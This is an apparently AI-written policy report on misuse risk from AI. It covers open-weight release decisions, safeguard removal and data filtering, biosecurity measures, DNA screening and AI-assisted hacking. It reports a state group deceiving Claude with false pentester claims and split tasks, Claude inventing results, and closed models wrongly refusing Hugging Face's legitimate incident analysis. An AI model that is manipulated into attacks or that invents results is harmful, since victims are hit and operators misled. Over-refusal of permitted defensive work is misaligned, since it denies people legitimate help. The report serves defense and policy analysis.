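Anthropic banned the consultant in Mali too late to stop the surveillance system, but the ban did end Claude's help. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't cut off a user, because the copies run on other people's computers. It also can't see what anyone asks or withdraw the model. It can publish a corrected version, but attackers can keep using the old one.

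Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that some monitoring is possible when companies host open models for customers who lack the hardware. A host knows which models it is running and could watch for misuse, though an attacker can look for a careless host.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can publish weights later if it keeps them private now, but it can't reverse a publication. In the invented example, keeping a model closed for half a year prevented 0.084 attacks after allowing for jailbreaks and theft. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the developer's tests missed something and the true figure is ten times higher. Publishing would then lead to an expected 0.16 additional attacks, almost double the original estimate. A developer that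 runs the model as a service could restrict it if it discovered the mistake.

A developer can approach the decision in four steps:

1. Estimate the marginal risk, compared with existing tools and with open models that people can already download.
2. Test the model as a capable attacker could alter it.
3. Count the benefits of publishing, including those to defenders.
4. Set the level of risk above which the weights stay private, and set it lower than for a model offered only as a service.

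### Estimating marginal risk

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed for estimating marginal risk. The assessor specifies who would attack and how, then estimates how large the risk is without open models and how well existing defenses protect against it. Next, the assessor gathers evidence of the risk the open model adds, analyzes how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

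To judge how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen, an assessor needs to know whether it answers questions about viruses, whether the novice could have found the answers with a search engine, and whether a DNA supplier would refuse the order anyway. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, hacking and scams, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to settle whether open models increase the risk of misuse.

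Small marginal risks can also add up over successive releases. Suppose each new open model raises the success rate of 1,000 would-be attackers by 0.05 percentage points over the previous one. Each release adds half a successful attack on average, which a developer might call negligible, but ten releases add five. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. One simple way to do this would be to report the added risk of every release relative to both the best current open model and the tools available in some fixed year.

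### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

Testing a model as released shows little about what an attacker could do with it, because the attacker can train it further. OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build one from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they removed the model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

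They compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1. It did worse than o3 at hacking.

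Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing the model might slightly increase the biological capability already available. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the altered model did not reach the High level. OpenAI published the weights.

This is a much better test than counting how often a model refuses, but it has errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. Most of the biology tests were written questions, which can't show how much a model helps someone in a laboratory. The test also measured what a skilled team could do in 2025, but people with later training methods and better tools will still have access to the weights.

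If misuse is the only catastrophic risk, these tests are easier to trust. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss what a model can do. But an obedient model would not hold back during a test unless someone had trained it to.

Few developers thoroughly evaluate the open-weight models they release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open-weight models and looked for them in 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

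### How easily safeguards come off

In 2026 a RAND team tested several capable open-weight models for biosecurity risks. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, reported that the models' abilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial, cheap and within reach of many capable actors. She also stressed that nobody has a good way to test how much AI helps with an attack from start to finish.

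Other tests support the finding about safeguards. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. For the largest models, however, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point considers removing refusals uncertain to succeed and often damaging to the model. A damaged model may still be good enough for someone who would otherwise have only a textbook.

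Most attackers don't need to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues note that one professional team can do it and publish the altered version for everyone else. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that searching Hugging Face for a term for versions without refusals returned more than 8,000 models. A developer worried about amateur attackers therefore still has to consider the most skilled person who might alter and share the model.

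A model's size is a better barrier to misuse, at least for a time. Running the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. But this protection is weakened by the smaller models that follow within a year and by hosts that rent out access to the large ones.

### Safeguards that survive alteration

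Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. A more durable approach is to keep the model from learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added later. Those safeguards often fail after a few dozen steps. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

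An attacker would therefore have to assemble a large collection of specialist texts and pay for the training, which would stop most amateurs but not a state program. But the filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without the reduction.

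A more serious gap in filtering is that a filtered model can still answer questions about biological threats if the user gives it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. How much this matters is unknown. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that a model ignorant of biology might be worse at finding and using the right papers, as human novices are, but reports no known direct test of this in large models. If the suggestion is right, filtering would be more useful against amateurs, who don't know which papers to supply.

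Researchers have also tried to make trained models forget dangerous knowledge, which is called "unlearning", or to build in refusals that resist further training. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that others have undone leading methods with very little additional training.

| Safeguard | If an attacker trains the model further | If an attacker supplies the dangerous text |
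|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Fails quickly | Fails once the refusals are gone |
| Filtered training data | Held up well in small models | Fails |
| Unlearning after training | Usually fails | Some methods work until someone alters the model |

Combining data filtering with unlearning leaves a model open to misuse, because an attacker can first undo the unlearning and then supply the text that was filtered out. Filtering is still worth doing for biology, where a developer can remove a fairly narrow body of knowledge without harming the model's general usefulness. It works much less well for hacking, because finding and exploiting software flaws takes largely the same skills as good programming.

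A developer could also confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model, as in the gradient routing that Wybitul proposed for access checks, and delete that part before publishing the weights. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, mentions his company's research on modular training with the firm AE Studio as a promising direction, but no one has shown that a frontier-scale model trained this way would withstand determined attackers.

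### Benefits and thresholds

Open weights let companies adapt a model to their own data without sending that data to anyone, and let outside scientists examine and repeat each other's work. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models spread the power to decide what AI may do, and reduce the risk that one flaw affects everybody who depends on the same model. They acknowledge limits, including that some research also requires the training data, which most developers keep private.

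If misuse were the only catastrophic risk, some of these benefits would matter less and others more. Research on a model's inner workings would matter less because nobody would need to check for hidden aims. Some people tolerate dangerous open models because they think openness reduces the larger risk of losing control of AI, but that reason would not apply if AI always obeyed. Spreading power would matter more, because a government or company that controlled the only strong models would be well placed to misuse them.

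Tse and colleagues propose three zones. In the green zone, where the risk is acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards, the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone it releases the model in stages or only to approved users, and in the red zone it suspends the release. The same capability would fall in a higher-risk zone for an open model than for a closed one, because a closed model's filters and bans reduce the risk. The zones also depend on society's defenses, so better screening of DNA orders could make it acceptable to publish a model that was previously too dangerous.

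The framework's example of a staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Z.AI let vetted security partners test the model first, then gave other users access through a service, and published the weights last. The example deserves some caution because Z.AI wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. GLM-5.3 is also the model that Epoch's researchers used to build attacks on unpatched Firefox browsers. Staging gave defenders some time, but publishing the weights was still irreversible.

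### Kimi K3 and the dispute of July 2026

Gupta reports in *Anthropic Finally Answered the Open Weights Letter* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, in mid-July 2026. Moonshot said the model trailed the best from Anthropic and OpenAI but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. American officials began debating how to respond, and technology companies feared restrictions on open models in general.

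More than 70 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter dated July 24. The list of signatories had grown to 235 by August 2 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions.

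Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for products that a company can recall. Published weights can't be recalled, so by the time harm is demonstrated, it may be too late to act. The letter's case for waiting is weakest for biological weapons, where a single demonstrated harm could be a pandemic. Waiting is more reasonable for fraud or ordinary hacking, where early harm is smaller and society has time to respond.

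Anthropic did not sign. Three days later Amodei replied on its website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He rejected barring American businesses from using Chinese models, on the grounds that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants to keep advanced chips from China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the first two measures, which hold back its competitors.

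Amodei and the letter both reject a ban but disagree over who gains from openness and whether tests should come first. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly with widely available materials, while producing a defense would take years. The letter's argument that defenders benefit from equal access fits software better, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair a flaw.

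The best evidence for the letter's side came from Hugging Face, whose staff turned to open models while investigating the July attack on its systems. CBS News reports that closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, had blocked their attempts to reverse-engineer the attack because the models misclassified the work as an attack. A trusted-access program could have avoided this, but only if Hugging Face had obtained approval beforehand. The case supports open models as strong as GLM-5.2, which trailed the frontier by several months, but it doesn't show that defenders need the best model to be public.

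Kimi K3 also prompted blunter comments. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that, without a major technical breakthrough in safety, publishing frontier weights was becoming too great a risk to national security, although he disliked that conclusion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company signed the letter, defended Chinese open models and said that depending on a single model would make the world much more vulnerable. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports both comments.

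### When developers abroad publish anyway

At the invented rate of 0.3 extra attacks a year, an American company that withholds its model prevents at most 0.05 attacks if a Chinese company is going to publish a similar one in two months. If an equivalent is already available, withholding prevents almost none and gives up the benefits of publishing. If misuse were the only catastrophic risk, the case for withholding American models would therefore be strongest for those well ahead of the best Chinese ones, and there would be little reason for stricter rules on those that only match them.

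Every developer, including the Chinese ones, can justify publishing a model by saying that a rival is about to publish a similar one. If they all publish for this reason, the best open models will improve faster than any of the developers would have chosen. Publishing can also bring the rival's release forward, because its engineers can study the published model and train their own models on its outputs, and the publisher can't stop them by banning their accounts. Before counting on a foreign release, a company should ask how much its own release would speed it up.

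Governments have few ways to stop foreign developers from publishing model weights. The Trump administration considered sanctions on companies that distill American models, which might persuade Moonshot to change its practices by driving away customers. Transformer argues that controls on chips would do more. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, reportedly told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, and that he expected shortages to last at least three years. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Kimi K3 was trained on Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. If he is right, Chinese developers can get around existing controls but still depend on American hardware. As Toner's argument implies, chip controls would at best delay the arrival of a given dangerous ability.

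In biology, governments might achieve more by asking foreign developers only to filter biological threats out of their training data, while they continue to publish their models. Developers would give up little that their customers want, and anyone could check compliance by testing the published models. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would also suffer from them, and Z.AI's framework already recommends filtering. GLM-5.3's staged release suggests that at least one Chinese developer is willing to delay publication because of misuse risks.

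One developer anywhere could undo much of such an agreement by publishing an unfiltered model of similar strength. In August 2026 RAND listed safeguards for open models among nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks, and found that several of the nine lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. A government that persuades some developers to filter their data should therefore use the time this gains to make the materials for an attack harder to get.

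## Preventing biological attacks beyond the AI model

Company classifiers, vetting of researchers and filtered training data make it harder to learn how to carry out a biological attack. Someone who has learned it still needs materials, equipment, practical skill, and weeks or months of undetected work. If misuse were the only catastrophic risk from AI, a planner would spend heavily on making these harder to obtain and the work harder to hide, because such obstacles remain in place when somebody publishes a stronger open model.

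Motive is also an obstacle, since people with the training to carry out a biological attack seldom want to. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the magazine that having the skill doesn't necessarily translate into wanting to use it. The worry about AI, however, concerns groups like Aum Shinrikyo, which had the motive but lacked the training.

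### What novices achieved with AI's help

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to get results in a laboratory.

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without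 the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the AI users (5.2 percent) and five of those without AI (6.6 percent) did. Active Site acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

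Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, which deserves less weight than their preregistered measure. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. Still, AI users got further at 21 of the 22 steps monitored, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

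These figures can replace the guess in the invented attack chain that AI would raise successes from one to four. Suppose that producing the weapon is a single task of this kind and AI helps with nothing else. If AI made that task 1.4 times as likely to succeed, expected successes would rise from one to 1.4, or to 2.6 at the top of the interval. Screening that made materials four times harder to get would cut these to roughly 0.4 and 0.7. A real attack involves several difficult tasks in a row, so the gains from AI could compound.

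Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately, so the results don't show that any participant could have set up a laboratory or finished a whole project. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, more practice with AI or automated laboratory equipment could increase how much AI helps.

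How long the result will hold depends on why AI helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. But researchers at RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models will make fewer mistakes, so incorrect advice is probably already less of an obstacle. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

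Expert opinion has been mixed since then. In July 2026, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reported that language models can give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. A month later, RAND's Steph Guerra said that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

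### RAND's nine measures

The strategy that RAND published in August 2026, with Guerra as lead author, is aimed at events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. In an interview that RAND (2026) published in October, Guerra said AI could contribute to such an event by helping people acquire a weapon, get around biosecurity controls, or design something that doesn't exist in nature. No single safeguard covers all three, so RAND recommends nine that overlap.

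| Approach | Measures | Attackers it is most likely to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access | Three measures for dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems | Individuals with little money or expertise |
| Screening materials | Wider checks on products and customers for the biological materials a weapon requires | Individuals who depend on commercial suppliers |
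| Detection | Real-time monitoring of AI use, and sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments | Attackers who can get past the barriers but leave traces |
| Deterrence | Early warning of outbreaks, attribution (working out who was responsible) and rapid response | Well-funded groups and states |

One reason for companies to share warning signs is that several signs together can reveal more than any one alone. An attacker might try several AI models, order from several DNA companies and buy equipment elsewhere. Each company would see something ambiguous, while the whole pattern would look alarming, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Suppose that AI companies, DNA companies and equipment suppliers each have an alarm that one in 100 innocent researchers sets off. Among a million innocent researchers,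 each alarm would flag 10,000 people, but if the alarms were independent, only about one person would set off all three. In reality they aren't independent, because a vaccine laboratory working on a dangerous virus would probably set off every one. Investigators would still need to know who people are and what they are working on.

No single company can assemble the pattern of what a scientist asks, buys and studies. A government that could do so would hold a detailed record of its scientists' activities. If misuse by the state is also a catastrophic risk, that record needs limits on who may search it and for what purpose.

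Deterrence works differently on different attackers. A state has territory, trade and leaders to lose, so it may hold back if others could trace an attack to it. The threat of being traced is weaker than it should be. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense finds that the United States is not fully ready to identify who was behind the next biological attack, and warns that AI could design agents that escape existing attribution methods. A cult that expects the end of the world may not care about being identified, but it might still be deterred if vaccines and protective equipment would make its attack fail. This is why RAND counts outbreak preparedness as deterrence as well as medicine.

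Much biological data is free to download, and restricting it would slow research that has nothing to do with weapons. Guerra therefore proposes putting only the datasets most open to misuse behind tiered access. Identifying those datasets will be difficult, because a dataset's value to an attacker may become clear only after someone has trained a model on it.

### How DNA screening works

Researchers often order custom DNA from companies that make it. These companies can check orders before filling them, which gives defenders a chance to stop an attack after the design stage, whatever AI model the attacker used.

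Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes, from inside the industry, how DNA synthesis companies usually screen orders. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the company investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many companies voluntarily follow a shared screening protocol. Gammack wants the law to require it, because screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means refusing a sale, while a competitor that skips it may win the order.

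Screening that compares sequences with known threats can miss a protein redesigned by AI, because its sequence may look unfamiliar even if the protein still works. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that they had used AI tools to design altered versions of known toxins and other dangerous proteins, then run the sequences through several screening programs. Some of the programs missed many of them. The researchers then worked with the programs' developers on improvements, after which the software caught, on average, about 97 percent of the versions that computer models predicted were most likely to still work. The team did not make the proteins to test those predictions.

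A catch rate of 97 percent is better than it looks if companies report the orders they flag, because an attacker who kept ordering until something got through would leave a trail. But the improvements don't cover organisms unlike anything in the databases. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls fixed lists insufficient for a world in which novel organisms are relatively easy to design, though it considers that ability well beyond today's most advanced AI.

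Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If attackers chose suppliers at random, 80 percent of suppliers screened, and nine in ten of those caught them, screening would stop 72 percent of attackers. In the invented chain, the chance of getting materials would fall from 10 to 2.8 percent, close to the fourfold reduction assumed there. But attackers who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from those. Sentinel therefore also wants policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

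Monrad and colleagues have championed screening DNA orders, but they acknowledge its limits. New laboratory techniques mean that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough, and AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate unless they are improved. Sentinel is funding checks on shorter sequences and better algorithms, and says it would make screening a lower priority if screening stopped working well. It has also started a program on other physical chokepoints, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and live pathogens. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on security for benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

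### What the law requires

The US government first issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010. The October 2023 executive order on AI made screening a condition of federal funding, and another order reversed that requirement in mid-2025, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The White House issued a replacement on November 5, 2026, 15 months after its own deadline. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027.

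*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA or RNA sequence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software rather than rely on suppliers' claims. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count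 against the whole institution.

The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that serves only those customers has little reason to pay for screening. A terrorist group is unlikely to have a federal research grant, so the policy could stop one only indirectly, if suppliers choose to screen every customer because that is simpler than running two systems. A later administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on available funding.

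Closing the gap requires legislation. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to regulate DNA suppliers. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June asking for mandatory screening, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Major American DNA companies have also endorsed legislation covering the whole US market, so the letter isn't just a way for AI companies to shift costs onto another industry.

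Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding screening rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must agree on before it becomes law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules on access to the US market may give foreign suppliers an economic incentive to screen, without a treaty. That would work best on suppliers with many American customers.

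China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which proposes adding the screening of DNA orders to the agenda of the US-China talks on AI. An agreement would be narrow, relatively easy to verify, and place little burden on AI developers. It would also apply to attackers who use Chinese open-weight models.

### Detecting and containing an outbreak

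If an attacker gets through every earlier barrier, the damage depends on how fast people notice the outbreak and slow it down. The Atlantic Council's July agenda covers surveillance, diagnostics, medical countermeasures and attribution.

Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. An outbreak of 100 infections that doubles every week reaches 1,600 after four weeks and 25,600 after eight, so finding it at four weeks leaves far fewer people to trace and treat. Hospitals usually test for the diseases that doctors suspect, so they can miss a new one for a while. Laboratories can read all the genetic material in sewage or airport wastewater and look for anything that is increasing, without needing a list of known threats. The drawback is that a new pathogen makes up a tiny share of a sewage sample until many people have it.

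Protective equipment and cleaner air help before anyone has identified the pathogen. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If good respirators halved that number, and ventilation, air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light cut the remainder by 40 percent, each person would infect 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak would shrink. Those reductions are invented, and they are optimistic because people infect their families at home, where they seldom wear respirators. A government would have to stockpile the equipment and improve buildings before an outbreak, since everyone would want the same supplies once it began.

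Vaccines take months to develop. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first widely used vaccines that December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, aims to cut the time from sequence to authorization to 100 days. In that time, about 14 weeks, an outbreak of 100 infections that doubled weekly would still reach about 1.6 million. If respirators and clean air stretched the doubling time to four weeks, the outbreak would reach about 1,100, and a vaccine could arrive while it was still small. Manufacturing and distributing the doses would add to the delay.

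These measures work mainly against contagious diseases that spread through the air. They would have done little about the anthrax letters, because anthrax doesn't ordinarily pass from person to person. They also protect against natural pandemics, which have killed more people than terrorists have. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, and COVID-19 has caused about 7 million confirmed deaths.

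The share of preparedness spending that should count as AI policy depends on how bad a deliberate attack would be. Suppose nature causes a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 once every 50 years, and AI-assisted attackers would cause one every 200. If both kinds did equal damage, four fifths of the benefit of preparedness would come from natural outbreaks, and a government could justify most of the spending even if it expected no AI-assisted attacks. If attacks were ten times as deadly as natural pandemics, as in the events RAND plans for, about 70 percent of the benefit would come from preventing deaths in attacks.

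## Strengthening cyber defense

Cyber defense has an advantage over biological defense. An AI that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the developer, who can often write a patch within days and send it to millions of machines at once.

Most cybercrime does its damage through thousands of separate thefts, frauds and ransom demands. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the worldwide cost at perhaps $500 billion a year, but notes that it is hard to estimate. A defense that stops half of all hackers is therefore a success, even though the same rate against bioterrorists may only postpone the disaster.

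### The race to patch

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same AI depends on how quickly developers patch flaws, how many users install the patches, and who gets the AI first. Suppose 100,000 machines run the same program. Defenders find a flaw on day 0. Attackers use weaker models and can't find it until day 120, close to the lower end of the lag between closed and open-weight models in hacking. The developer publishes a patch on day 30, and every 30 days after that, half of the remaining unpatched machines install it. By day 120 the number has halved three times:

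machines still open = all machines × 0.5^(days since the patch ÷ days for half the rest to install it) = 100,000 × 0.5^(90 ÷ 30) = 12,500

| Change to the example | Machines still open when attackers find the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 12,500 |
| The patch takes 60 days | 25,000 |
| Half the rest install every 45 days | 25,000 |
| One machine in five never installs the patch | 30,000 |
| Attackers find the flaw on day 60 | 50,000 |
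| Attackers find the flaw before the patch | 100,000 |

A longer head start helps only the machines that eventually install the patch. If attackers needed 240 days instead of 120, the delay would leave fewer than 1,000 machines vulnerable in the original example, but more than 20,000 if one in five never updated.

The example also leaves out the serious danger that attackers can study a patch to learn what it repaired, as researchers at Epoch AI did when they had GLM-5.3 build attacks on Firefox from published fixes. If attackers can do this in a day, their skill at finding flaws hardly matters. In the example, almost all 100,000 machines are then open to attack on day 31, and half still are on day 60. Software companies and researchers usually wait about 45 days after a patch to publish details of the flaw, so that users have time to update. That wait protects users much less when attackers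 can work out the details from the patch.

### What AI can do for hackers

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step attack on AISI's simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. A later version finished it in six of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version also completed a second network, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network in three of ten attempts.

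These simulations are easier than most real targets because the attacker starts inside the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AI models' hacking ability has improved quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. More recently, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that the security firm Irregular ran with OpenAI (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

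Criminals and spies already use AI for much of the work in cyberattacks. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors, was using Claude to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and gave approval before Claude exploited a flaw, used stolen passwords or copied data out. They got Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defenses, and by dividing the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate.

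In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. At ten minutes per attack, one operator could supervise 48 attacks in an eight-hour day, so AI could greatly increase the number of attacks even without making any of them more sophisticated. GTG-1002 relied mostly on free hacking tools that anyone can download.

The campaign was less successful than its scale suggests. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins, though it could see only the activity within Claude. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

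A year later, Anthropic claimed that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals, CyberScoop reports. Its cases include Chinese undergraduates who ran a workshop for producing exploits. But Anthropic can describe only the operations it caught, and the most skilled state hackers are probably the hardest to catch.

### Giving defenders the model first

Differential access means giving defenders stronger capabilities than the general public gets, or giving them access earlier. A proposal from June 2025 described three versions. Developers would promote low-risk hacking capabilities widely, offer medium-risk ones to vetted defenders under controls, and deny the riskiest to all but a select few. Some defenders would have access even in the strictest version, because attackers can steal a model, use an open one or build their own, and companies' security staff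 would otherwise have to defend against tools they weren't allowed to use.

Under the proposal, a defender needs more security experience to qualify for a more powerful model. This makes leaks less likely but means the worst-protected organizations get access last. The proposal would help them indirectly, by giving their software suppliers access or by having a trusted operator run test attacks on their systems.

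Project Glasswing followed this pattern. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

The partners passed 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. But Anthropic also published figures in May for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, and these show how far fixing lags behind finding:

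| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

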